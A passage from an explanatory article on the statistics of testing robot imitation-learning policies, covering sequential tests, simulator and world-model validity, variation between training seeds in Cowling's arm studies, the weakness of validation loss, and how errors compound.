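The test divides that 5% risk of error across its trials. Using much of it early can reveal large differences in a few trials, but leaves less for comparing policies with similar success rates. STEP optimises this division, and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the two policies are still too close when the trials run out, the test ends without deciding which is better.

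A sequential test shows which policy is better, but it overestimates the winner's success rate on average because it tends to stop when the winner has just had a lucky stretch. In the example with ten or 20 trials, the developer would on average report 82% for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. A buyer who wants to compare the winner with her target success rate needs a fresh batch of trials, with the number fixed in advance.

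### A large study done carefully

The Toyota study, which shares several researchers with STEP, compared success rates using an older sequential test, published by T. L. Lai in 1988. The study examined "large behavior models", policies that learn many tasks, in this case from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on one task at a time and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. For each combination of task, policy and condition, they ran 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones, totaling 1,800 real and over 47,000 simulated rollouts. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 50 trials give an interval of about 13 percentage points either way, and 200 trials give about 7.

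Three policies make three pairs to compare, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false positive. Barreiros and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold for each pair, which kept the overall chance of a false positive on each task at 5%. They did not correct for the number of tasks, so one or two of the results for individual tasks may be due to chance.

Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned models did better than the policies trained from scratch, both in simulation and on real robots, and matched them with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. The evidence is weaker for individual tasks. On 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three under familiar conditions, and better on ten after the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting, textures and camera positions. It was clearly worse on one task, turning a cup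 upside down, where it never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model showed no consistent advantage.

The study also shows that scoring partial progress is useful when few trials succeed. It compared the two kinds of policy on five long real-world tasks, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. Success rates distinguished them on two tasks, while the share of completed steps distinguished them on four.

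Barreiros and colleagues conclude that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, since many effects in their own study appeared only with larger samples than usual. They deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because policies are easiest to distinguish at that rate. Their success rates therefore don't estimate reliability in use. Their intervals also leave out the variation between training runs.

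### Simulators as substitutes for trials

A simulator removes much of the labour because it can give every policy exactly the same start, score each trial automatically and run thousands of trials without anyone resetting a table. However, its results may not carry over to real robots. The Toyota study ran two of its tasks, moving a kiwi to the centre of the table and turning a mug upright, both in simulation and on real robots under familiar conditions.

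| Task and policy | Simulator | Real robot | Real robot with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi, trained from scratch | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, pretrained only | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug, trained from scratch | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, pretrained only | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

The time limit explains much of the gap for the mug, but not for the fine-tuned policy with the kiwi. In simulation that policy often stayed at its starting pose, while on the real robot it hardly paused. The simulator results slightly favored the kiwi policy trained from scratch, which did about half as well as the fine-tuned one on the real robot. The comparison does not test the simulator alone, because only the pretrained model was identical in both settings. The researchers trained the other policies separately for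 each setting and did not try to match the simulator exactly to the real stations. Still, a developer would need to check a simulator against real trials of the same checkpoint before using it to choose a policy.

### World models as substitutes for trials

A learned world model is a newer kind of simulator that generates a video of what would follow from the robot's actions, instead of calculating physics from a hand-built scene. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested its own world model on six policies from RoboArena, a public ranking of general-purpose robot policies. Each policy had 90 real sessions, matched across policies. For each session, the world model received the first camera observation and the policy's sequence of actions, then generated the rest of the video. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

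The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.41 percentage points on average. The predictions reversed the order of no two policies, although they tied two whose real totals differed by a single session. This is impressive for ranking policies that differ widely.

With only six policies, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.85 to 0.998 by a standard calculation. The method also may not have been able to replace the real sessions. A policy chooses later actions based on the results of earlier ones. If the action sequences came from recordings of the real sessions, as the description suggests, the robot had already done each trial, and the world model only reconstructed the outcome. The recordings could also contain clues about the outcome, since a robot that misses an object often reaches for it again. A stronger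 test would have the policy respond to the generated video from start to finish, without using recordings of real sessions.

### Whether average agreement covers rare failures

Good agreement on averages is very weak evidence that the world model can predict rare failures. A policy that fails once in 500 episodes has an 84% chance of not failing in 90 sessions, so a test of this size would usually contain no such failure for the model to predict. The average error of 2.41 points is also 12 times the picking arm's allowed failure rate of 0.2%.

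A small rate of misjudgement can hide the difference between a good policy and a very good one. Suppose a world model wrongly turns 2% of successes into failures and 3% of failures into successes. For policies with true success rates of 30% and 70%, it would predict 31.5% and 69.5%, which are close to the true rates. For policies that fail in 2% and 0.2% of episodes, it would predict failure rates of 3.9% and 2.2%. A tenfold difference in failure rate would look less than twofold, and the better policy would appear to fail 11 times as often as it does.

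The errors may also make a policy look more reliable than it is. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and Tu and colleagues found that six other world models generally reproduced failed episodes less accurately than successful ones. They suspect that these models drift towards predicting success. Their own model reproduced both almost equally well after extra training on actions they had altered, for example by reopening the gripper or shifting the arm. That training covers kinds of failure that someone thought of in advance, but a rare failure may have another cause, such as a loose strap that catches on the edge of a bin.

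A tester can use an imperfect simulator if she corrects its results with real trials. She runs the policy from many starting conditions in simulation, repeats a smaller set of them on the robot, and adds the average difference between real and simulated results to the simulated success rate. If the policy succeeds half the time and the real and simulated outcomes differ on 10% of starts, equally often in each direction, she needs only 40% as many real trials as without the simulator. For an arm that fails in 0.2% of picks, the method saves real trials only if the outcomes differ on fewer than about 0.2% of starts. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 1,500 real picks with no differences, as many as she would need to test the arm directly.

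## Differences between training runs and the choice of a model to deploy

Each set of trials tests one checkpoint. If a developer trains again on the same demonstrations with a different seed, she gets a different policy, and its success rate may be almost the same or far lower. She therefore has to decide how many models to train, which one to deploy, and how much to rely on earlier test results after the next training run.

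Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem first. Cowling credits Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) with showing that differences between seeds, combined with small numbers of training runs, distort conclusions about which algorithm is better. In imitation learning, researchers must also choose which checkpoint to take from a run. They usually choose by validation loss, the training objective calculated on demonstrations the model did not train on, but this can be a poor guide. Cowling's second study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, cites the 2021 robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50–100% worse than the best one.

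### Four policies on one arm

Cowling's two studies from October 2026 examine this kind of variation on a real robot in unusual detail. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of the ball-and-basket task, with two red balls on the table as distractors. Cowling held back 25 and arranged the other 200 into nested sets, so that all models trained on 50 demonstrations, for example, used the same 50. Cowling planned to train four seeds of each policy on each set, but only ACT and SmolVLA had all four; π0.5 had three models per set and Diffusion Policy had two. The studies tested every model on the same ten ball placements. Including repeat tests and side experiments, they scored 1,340 episodes.

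The table gives successes over episodes. The figures for Diffusion Policy come from demonstrations without their idle opening seconds.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

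With little data, the large pretrained model, π0.5, scored far higher than ACT. From 100 demonstrations on, ACT scored higher, though the small gap could be due to chance. Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so the π0.5 models with 200 demonstrations trained on each recorded frame only about twice and may have needed longer training. The curves therefore don't show that more data stopped helping π0.5.

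For π0.5, how Cowling fine-tuned the model mattered more than the amount of data. The first attempt used low-rank adapters, a memory-saving method that here trained 0.07% of the model's weights, and succeeded in 4 of 110 episodes. Training the whole action expert instead gave the results in the table, 130 successes in 200. Someone who had tried only the first method would have concluded that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm.

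### Testing the same checkpoint twice

A developer needs to know how much a single checkpoint's score varies between repeat tests before attributing a bad score to the seed. In the twelve pairs of repeat tests, the two scores differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten. This is roughly what chance would produce, since two fair coins tossed ten times each differ by about 1.8 heads on average. Cowling calculates that two ten-episode tests must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

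Some scores changed by much more than two when the test was repeated. One Diffusion Policy checkpoint scored seven out of ten, then two out of ten when Cowling tested it again six days later. A developer who had run only the first test might have deployed it.

### Differences between seeds

The next table gives each model's successes out of ten. An arrow means that Cowling tested the same checkpoint again.

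| Policy | 50 demonstrations | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 2, 6, 6, 4 | 7, 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 8, 9 |
| π0.5 | 9→6, 5, 7 | 6→8, 8, 8 | 8→7, 8, 6 |
| SmolVLA | 3, 9, 3, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| Diffusion Policy | 4→7→8, 3→3 | 6, 0→0 | 3, 7→2 |

For π0.5, the differences between models are no larger than chance would produce. The same is mostly true for ACT, with seed 0 as a possible exception. The ACT model that failed three times with 100 demonstrations used seed 0, and models with that seed did worst or tied for worst at four of the five amounts of data. Over all five amounts, they succeeded in 19 of 50 episodes, against 27 or 28 for each of the other seeds. The seed could plausibly have caused this, because it sets ACT's starting weights, so every seed-0 model started from the same ones. But Cowling noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and doesn't claim that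 it is real.

SmolVLA models trained with different seeds do seem to differ, mostly in how often the arm starts moving. If the four models trained on 200 demonstrations all had the same chance of starting, results as uneven as the 2, 3, 6 and 10 starts mentioned earlier would occur about once in a thousand experiments. When the arm did start, the models succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 trials, which shows no clear difference in skill.

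The two Diffusion Policy models differed in how well they recovered from a missed grasp. At 100 demonstrations, both usually missed the ball on the first grasp, but one recovered well enough to get the ball between its jaws in 7 of 10 episodes, and the other in only 2 of 20. At 200 demonstrations, the order of the two seeds reversed, at least until the repeat test, so a developer could not rely on either seed number to produce the better model.

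### Arms that never start

Failure to start also explains the odd dip in SmolVLA's overall success rate after 50 demonstrations, as the arm froze in more episodes. Among episodes in which it moved, the success rate was 66% with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200.

The commands themselves stayed close to the starting pose, so the motors were not at fault. The likely cause is the idle period at the start of the demonstrations, which lasted a median of 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so for the first frames of most demonstrations, the correct prediction was to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the moment when the operator started moving. This explanation is incomplete at best, because π0.5 also predicts only about 1.7 seconds and never froze.

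Cutting the idle stretch from the recordings nearly eliminated Diffusion Policy's failures to start, as described earlier. As a control, Cowling retrained one model on the uncut recordings and tested it alongside the others. It failed to start in nine of ten episodes, which rules out a change in the equipment between the two rounds of tests as the explanation. Lighting had a smaller effect. The tests ran at about half the brightness of the demonstrations, and under brighter light the Diffusion Policy models trained on uncut recordings started in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2. Brighter light made little difference to SmolVLA, which started in 36 of 50 episodes instead of 32. Nobody has yet retrained SmolVLA on the cut recordings, so its freezing may have a different cause.

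A developer can automate the cutting. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, delete any stretch longer than a set number of steps in which the gripper barely moves, both from frame to frame and overall. They filter movements that the robot generated itself, but the rule would work on demonstrations too. It needs some care because a pause can be part of the task. For example, if a robot has to wait for a green light, filtered recordings would teach it to go while the light is still red.

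### Why validation loss misses this

Because robot trials are slow, an offline metric that could identify the best model would be very useful. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* tests two candidates, validation loss and action error, on the 25 demonstrations that Cowling held back. Action error is the average absolute difference between the joint positions the policy outputs and those the operator commanded, over the steps the robot would carry out before its next observation. The study compares the scores of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 real episodes.

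Action error reflected how many demonstrations a model was trained on, which Cowling already knew, but it did not help in choosing between seeds. Across ACT's 20 models, its rank correlation with success was −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower error always goes with a higher success rate. The number of demonstrations can explain this correlation, because more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. When Cowling simulated an error that reflected only the number of demonstrations, the correlation was −0.89. Among ACT models trained on the same demonstrations, the actual correlation was +0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other policies showed the same pattern.

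Prediction error was a misleading guide for choosing between policies. With 200 demonstrations, the kinds of model with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 episodes. The comparison with ACT is partly unfair, because predictions get worse further into the future and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy over 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of that gap came from SmolVLA's failures to start.

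Held-back demonstrations can't contain an arm that never starts, because the operator always moved eventually. They also include idle opening frames, where standing still is the correct answer, so a policy that will freeze on the robot scores well on those frames. Offline action error becomes informative again when episodes with freezing are excluded. Among SmolVLA episodes in which the arm moved, action error and success had a correlation of −0.81, although that comparison still mixes models trained on different amounts of data.

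Validation loss has a further problem for policies that generate movements by refining noise. It measures how well the model repairs corrupted demonstrations, averaged over all levels of corruption, rather than the quality of the final movement. During training, the validation loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose two- to fivefold while their action error stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended all of these runs at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training.

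The study still recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to catch broken runs. It also proposes a quick test for freezing, which shows the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checks whether its commands would move the arm within a second. Cowling hasn't tried this yet. If it works, it would catch freezing, the fault that contributed most to the differences between SmolVLA's seeds, before anyone sets up a physical trial.

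### How far the two studies can be trusted

These results all come from one task on one arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The second study reuses the first study's models and episodes, so it doesn't replicate the first. The operator who recorded the demonstrations also scored the trials and knew which model was running. Checking the scores against recordings later could correct mistakes about whether the arm moved or held the ball, but not the effect on the results if the operator placed the balls more carefully for a favoured model. Cowling also tested the policies on different days and in different light, and made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

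The small number of seeds is the most important limitation for choosing a model. With four seeds and ten episodes each, the experiment could detect only very large differences between seeds. The results for ACT and π0.5 therefore show only that the seeds differ by less than the experiment could detect, which could still be ten percentage points. Cowling tested only the last checkpoint of every run, so the studies don't show whether an earlier one would have done better on the robot.

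### Subtracting the test noise

A developer who has trained several seeds can estimate how much they really differ. The success rates she observes vary for two reasons: the models differ, and each test has some luck in it. The two variances add up, so she can subtract the second from the total:

seed variance ≈ variance of observed rates − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Here p̂ is a model's observed success rate and n is its number of trials. (The divisor is n − 1 because p̂ is itself an estimate.)

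SmolVLA's four models trained with 200 demonstrations scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of ten. Their mean success rate is 37.5%, and the variance of the four rates is 0.0625, a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Some of that variance comes from testing each model only ten times. This part averages (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.21)/4, divided by 9, or about 0.021. The remaining 0.042 is due to the seeds and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 points. A fifth model could therefore easily have a success rate of 20% or 55%.

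That figure is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for it, based on only four models, runs from zero to beyond 50 points, the largest possible standard deviation for a set of success rates. The rates of starting give a firmer result because they are further apart. The same calculation for 2, 3, 6 and 10 starts out of ten gives about 33 points. For ACT with 200 demonstrations, the subtraction gives a negative number, so the test was too small to reveal any seed variance.

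The split also shows how to allocate a fixed number of trials. Suppose the seed standard deviation is 20 points and a developer can run 40 trials to estimate how good a training recipe is on average. If she runs them all on one model, her standard error is about 22 points, nearly all of it from not knowing whether that model is typical. With ten trials on each of four models, it drops to about 12.5 points, and with five on each of eight models, to about 10. A buyer, however, will run one particular checkpoint, so the average over other seeds is of little use to her and she should use all her trials on that checkpoint.

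### How large seed effects are elsewhere

Other studies report widely different sizes for the effect, in large part because they average over different things. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with two seeds for each of 25 combinations of model size and amount of data. The two success rates differ by less than two points in 19 of the 25 pairs, and the largest gap is four points. Together, the pairs suggest a standard deviation between seeds of about 1.2 points, including any remaining test noise.

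That is far smaller than SmolVLA's 20 points, but each figure is an average over 23 tasks. If a seed makes a policy better at some tasks and worse at others, the differences largely cancel in the average. If the effects on different tasks are independent, a difference of 1.2 points in the average would correspond to nearly six points on a typical single task. A robot used for only one task, such as opening drawers, would be exposed to that larger difference.

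Averaging over tasks can hide large differences between training runs. The benchmark in *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) tests whether a simulated humanoid does better with a camera in its movable head than with a fixed one. Spigler trained the policies for one robot three times. Averaged over five tasks, the head camera was ahead in all three runs, by 8 to 23 points. On one task, in which the robot has to wait for a light to turn green before it picks something up, the head camera was 23 points behind in one run and 37 points ahead in another. With 96 episodes per policy, the standard error of each gap is at most about seven points, so test noise can't explain a 60-point swing. Each gap compares two trained policies, so it reflects chance variation in the training of both. Someone who saw only the run in which the head camera was 23 points behind would have had strong statistical evidence that the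 fixed camera was better for this task, but would have been wrong to expect the same result after retraining.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 pretrained vision models by building the same kind of policy on each. For the main comparison, they trained each policy once and tested it with three "evaluation seeds", which change the test episodes but not the model. The top two vision models on the kitchen tasks scored 35.39% and 34.78%, each with a stated deviation of about 1.4 points. That deviation describes how much the score would vary if they tested the same policy again, but not how much it would vary if they retrained the policy, as a developer who copies the recipe will do.

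Judging from these few studies, seeds seem to matter most when training leaves a policy near the boundary between two quite different behaviours, such as moving and staying put, or recovering from a missed grasp and giving up. A small change in the weights can then change what the robot does in most episodes. This guess fits the results for SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, but nobody has tested it directly.

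### Training noise and weight averaging

Small differences in weights are unavoidable because each training update uses a random batch of examples, so the weights keep changing slightly even after the loss has levelled off. Two checkpoints saved a few hundred updates apart can have nearly the same error on held-out demonstrations and still output slightly different movements.

When two checkpoints are tested on a recording, a small difference between their predictions stays small, because the next image comes from the demonstration whatever the policy predicts. On a robot, the arm's new position determines the next image, so errors can compound. Suppose that two checkpoints differ by 1 millimetre at the first decision and that each later decision increases the difference by 5%. After 60 decisions they are 19 millimetres apart, enough to miss a ball 29 millimetres wide. If each decision instead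 reduces the difference by 5%, it almost disappears. The same small variation in training can therefore be harmless on one task and determine whether the robot succeeds on another.

A common way to reduce variation from one update to the next is to average the policy's weights. During training, the computer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. If that fraction is one in a thousand, the copy is roughly an average over the last thousand updates. The robot then runs this copy, which is called an exponential moving average.

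Averaging the weights made no measurable difference in most of Cowling's comparisons. Models of π0.5 trained with averaging succeeded in 33 of 50 episodes, and those trained without it succeeded in 34 of 50 on the same placements. Diffusion Policy on the cut recordings succeeded in 15 of 40 episodes with averaging and 31 of 80 without. Cowling's explanation is that these training recipes shrink the updates to almost nothing by the end of training, so the jitter dies out by itself and the averaged weights end up close to the final ones.

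In the one exception, two Diffusion Policy models trained with averaging on the uncut recordings started in 12 of 20 episodes, while their counterparts without averaging started in 2 of 20. Cowling trained and tested the two pairs separately, on different days, so the difference may have had nothing to do with averaging. ACT would be the obvious method to test for a benefit, because its updates stay the same size throughout training, but none of the comparisons included it. These results are therefore a reason not to expect much from averaging when a recipe already shrinks its updates during training, but they provide little evidence about recipes that don't.

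### Choosing one model

The safest way to choose a model is to train several, compare them on the robot, and then test the winner again. The second test is necessary because the winner has usually been lucky. If four policies all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten trials, the best score averages 6.6 out of ten and is seven or more in 53% of comparisons. More candidates inflate the best score further. With five checkpoints from each of four runs, all with the same 50% success rate, the best of the 20 would average 7.9.

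When the models differ in their true success rates, the best model's lead is partly real. SmolVLA's best model scored seven out of ten, 32.5 points above the average of the four. By the estimate above, two thirds of the variance between the scores came from the seeds and one third from luck, so a reasonable guess at its true success rate is the average plus two thirds of the lead, or 59%. If the seeds didn't differ at all, the best guess would be the average, 37.5%. Cowling had a similar experience with π0.5. A pilot model scored nine out of ten, which led Cowling to adopt its training recipe, and a model trained afterwards with the same recipe and data scored six, then eight.

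The number of candidates worth training depends on how much success rates vary between seeds. If they vary as much as SmolVLA's, three or four extra runs are well worth the money, since each took under three hours on a rented graphics processor and the best policy succeeded six more times in ten than the worst. If they vary by only about a percentage point, the developer would do better to spend the money on more demonstrations.

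She can discard some candidates without a full test. She can identify broken runs from their action error, and models that freeze badly by starting them a few times from the rest pose. Ranking the remaining candidates is harder when they are all good, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time will both usually fail at most once in ten trials.

A developer can make the task harder, to help tell the models apart, by adding a small random error to every command before it reaches the motors. The developer tests all the models from the same starting positions and increases the error until a typical model fails about half the time. The success rate should fall least for policies that correct their own deviations. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in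 simulation, pushing on the scene with increasing force at the start of each episode. The success of policies trained using demonstrations dropped quickly, while policies that had practised from a very wide range of starting situations were barely affected. But the test compared training methods, which differ far more than seeds do, so it is unproven whether added noise correctly ranks models that differ only in their seed.

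The check for freezing has to come first and without noise, because random errors can nudge a frozen arm out of its rest pose and hide the fault. The noise test can be run safely in a simulator, but simulated success rates can be far from the real ones on particular tasks. The camera-based policies that Yin and colleagues trained in simulation inserted a drawer in 84% of simulated episodes and 15% of real ones, and put a peg in a hole in 55% of simulated episodes and 85% of real ones. The noise test should therefore only produce a shortlist, and ordinary trials on the real robot should decide between the models on it.

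The developer then runs a fresh set of trials on the best model, as she would after a sequential test, and bases the acceptance decision only on those. If the model fails, she can test the runner-up, but that gives her a second chance to pass by luck. To account for this, she should set a stricter threshold for each model in advance, as she would if she planned to check the results of one test several times.

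### After retraining

A retrained model may be much more or less reliable than the previous one, even if the developer changes only the seed. Two SmolVLA training runs, for example, scored 1 and 7 out of ten. Keeping the same seed doesn't prevent this variation once the developer adds demonstrations, because the model then sees different data in a different order. A retrained model therefore needs to pass its own acceptance test before it replaces the old checkpoint.

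Skipping this step is risky even when earlier versions all did well. The picking arm, for example, is allowed to fail in only 0.2% of picks, and even the small differences between seeds in WorldToken were about six times that. The WorldToken policies succeeded roughly half the time, and the spread may well shrink as success approaches 100%, but none of these studies measured it there. Until a developer has tested several of her own retrained models at that level, she can't assume that they share a failure rate.

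The starting positions where earlier models failed make a good first test for a new model, which can be rejected without further testing if it fails on them again. Passing is less conclusive, because retraining can introduce failures at positions where the old model was reliable.

The length of an acceptance test limits how often retraining makes sense. The picking arm's test takes three hours, so a new model every week is practical. The home robot's test takes three weeks of normal use. If its maker retrains every month, each model will still be in testing for most of the time before the next one replaces it. The maker can shorten the test to a day by running the same checkpoint on 21 robots, as long as their cameras and joints are similar enough for the results to apply to all of them.

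## Why the same policy succeeds in one episode and fails in the next

When Cowling tested the same checkpoints twice on the same ball placements, the outcome changed for a third of the placements. The weights were identical both times, so the cause lay in the scene, the random numbers or the hardware. A developer has to find out which, because new gripper pads won't help a policy whose random sampling is at fault. The causes below are listed roughly in the order they act during an episode.

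### Differences in the starting scene

Nobody can reset a scene exactly. A ball put back on its mark may lie 3 millimetres from where it was, and the arm comes to rest in a slightly different pose. The policy computes the arm's movements from the camera image, so each difference changes those movements a little. The change is usually harmless, but it can decide whether the episode succeeds when the situation is near the limit of what the policy has learned to handle.

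In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how far they could move the target object from its position in the demonstrations before policies failed at simulated tabletop tasks. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, stopped succeeding once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. Even when the object had moved only slightly, the arm tended to reach for its old position. If an object is near the edge of the region where a policy succeeds, a small error in resetting its position could turn a success into a failure.

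### Random sampling of movements

Because diffusion and flow-matching policies generate movements from random noise, the same image can lead to a different movement each time. Suppose the operator went round a cup on the left in 70% of the demonstrations and on the right in the rest. A well-trained policy will reproduce roughly that split. If the right-hand route takes the robot's elbow too close to a shelf, up to three episodes in ten will fail, even though the scene looks the same every time.

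Removing the randomness might not help, because a policy trained to output the average movement would steer between the two routes and hit the cup. But random sampling also occasionally produces a movement that no operator would make, and the policy draws new noise for every chunk. If a pick takes ten chunks and one bad chunk ruins it, the picking arm stays under its 0.2% failure limit only if fewer than about one chunk in 5,000 is bad.

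### Conflict between successive chunks

Two consecutive chunks can each be sensible but incompatible. Suppose the first chunk starts moving the arm round the left of the cup. After 20 of its 50 actions, the policy takes a new image and draws new noise, and the next chunk goes right. The arm reverses, and may hit the cup or waver in front of it until time runs out. If every chunk chose its route independently with the 70–30 split, the first two would agree only 58% of the time. In practice, once the arm is well to the left, the new image makes the left route more likely, so most conflicts should come early. Agia calls failures of this kind erratic and detects them by measuring the disagreement between chunks, as a later section describes.

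The developer can reduce the number of switches by having the robot carry out more of each chunk before it takes a new image, but the robot then reacts later when the ball rolls.

### Contact

An error of a millimetre or two rarely matters while the arm moves through the air, but it can determine whether the episode succeeds when a plug meets a socket. A plug slightly off-centre slides in, while one a millimetre further off catches on the rim and tilts in the fingers, so every later movement starts from a bad grip. The camera may not show this, because the hand hides the point of contact.

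To measure how much touch helps, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RealDexUMI*, trained policies with and without touch readings for a robot hand that has a camera in the palm and pressure sensors in the fingertips. Each policy had 20 trials per task on the real robot. Without touch, successes fell from 17 to 9 at inserting a plug and from 16 to 11 at picking up tea with tweezers, but only from 20 to 18 at moving a cube, which needs less precision.

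Policies trained to reproduce the operator's commands averaged 88.75% success over eight tasks, while policies trained to reproduce the measured finger positions averaged 51.25%. When the fingers close on an object, the object stops them, but the operator keeps commanding them to close further, which makes them squeeze it. A policy that copies only the measured positions doesn't learn to squeeze, so its grip may fail at the first disturbance.

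### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A small error in any of these stages can take the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers. There it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further away. This is called compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

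The argument is short. Suppose an episode has T steps, and in the states a demonstrator would visit, the policy chooses a different action with probability e at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in those states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and that step and all the later ones are lost. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

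eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

If e is only the average probability of a mistake per step, all the risk may fall on the first step. The probability of a mistake on that step is then eT, and the mistake spoils all T steps, which gives the published bound of eT².

With 100 steps per episode and a mistake rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers from a mistake loses about 4.9 steps per episode on average. With 200 steps it loses about 18.8, nearly four times as many. The share of failed episodes grows more slowly, from 9.5% to 18%, because each episode can fail only once. To fail only one pick in 500, a picking arm that makes 100 decisions per pick and never recovers must make no more than about one mistake in 50,000 decisions.

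The bound assumes that an action is either right or wrong, that a step costs at most 1, and that a mistake may be impossible to undo. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that if any single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the loss is at most uTe. If u is 5, the 100-step task loses at most half a step on average and the 200-step task at most one. However, e in this bound must be the mistake rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Ordinary demonstrations contain few of those states, so low error on held-back recordings doesn't show that e is low.

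### What changes with continuous movements

A robot's joint command never exactly matches the operator's, so if any difference counts as a mistake, every action is a mistake and the bound is useless. For continuous movements, success depends on whether a small deviation shrinks or grows.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy's error can grow exponentially, even when disturbances in the system die out on their own and the demonstrator is steady. The proof uses pairs of systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. The correction that steadies one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. A learner that outputs one smooth response to each state therefore gets at least one of the two systems wrong.

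In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation drifted far off course. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions without new observations in between helped further. Yet applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show that a particular robot arm behaves this way. Its exceptions include policies that execute actions in chunks, and cases where the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

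*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why it helps to execute actions in chunks. If the system the policy controls is stable, a deviation fades while the robot carries out a chunk, before the policy can react to it and make it worse. With long enough chunks, the total error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the episode lasts. The robot has to execute the long chunks, not just predict them. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate.

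Many arms meet the stability condition in free space because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand back to its commanded position. But that controller won't bring back a ball that has rolled away, so the guarantee is weakest when the robot handles loose objects.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunking with policies that compute a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. These delayed policies do about as well as chunking, so making fewer decisions can't be the reason chunking works. The paper also proves that without stability, error can still grow exponentially even with chunking. Over H steps, the worst-case growth is 2ᴴ for a policy that reacts at every step and at least (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ for one that uses chunks of k actions. Over 100 steps, chunks of ten lower the worst case from about 10³⁰ to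 at least about 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to be reassuring.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests whether the condition holds in practice by measuring how errors grow or shrink from individual states. States in which errors clearly shrank were uncommon, and growth was common where the measurement was conclusive. The rate depended strongly on the state. It also depended on how far ahead the error was measured, because errors grow quickly at first and then level off. This variation helps explain why the same slip can be harmless in one episode and cause failure in the next. The paper concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, since ordinary imitation doesn't reliably produce it.

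### Tests that change one factor at a time

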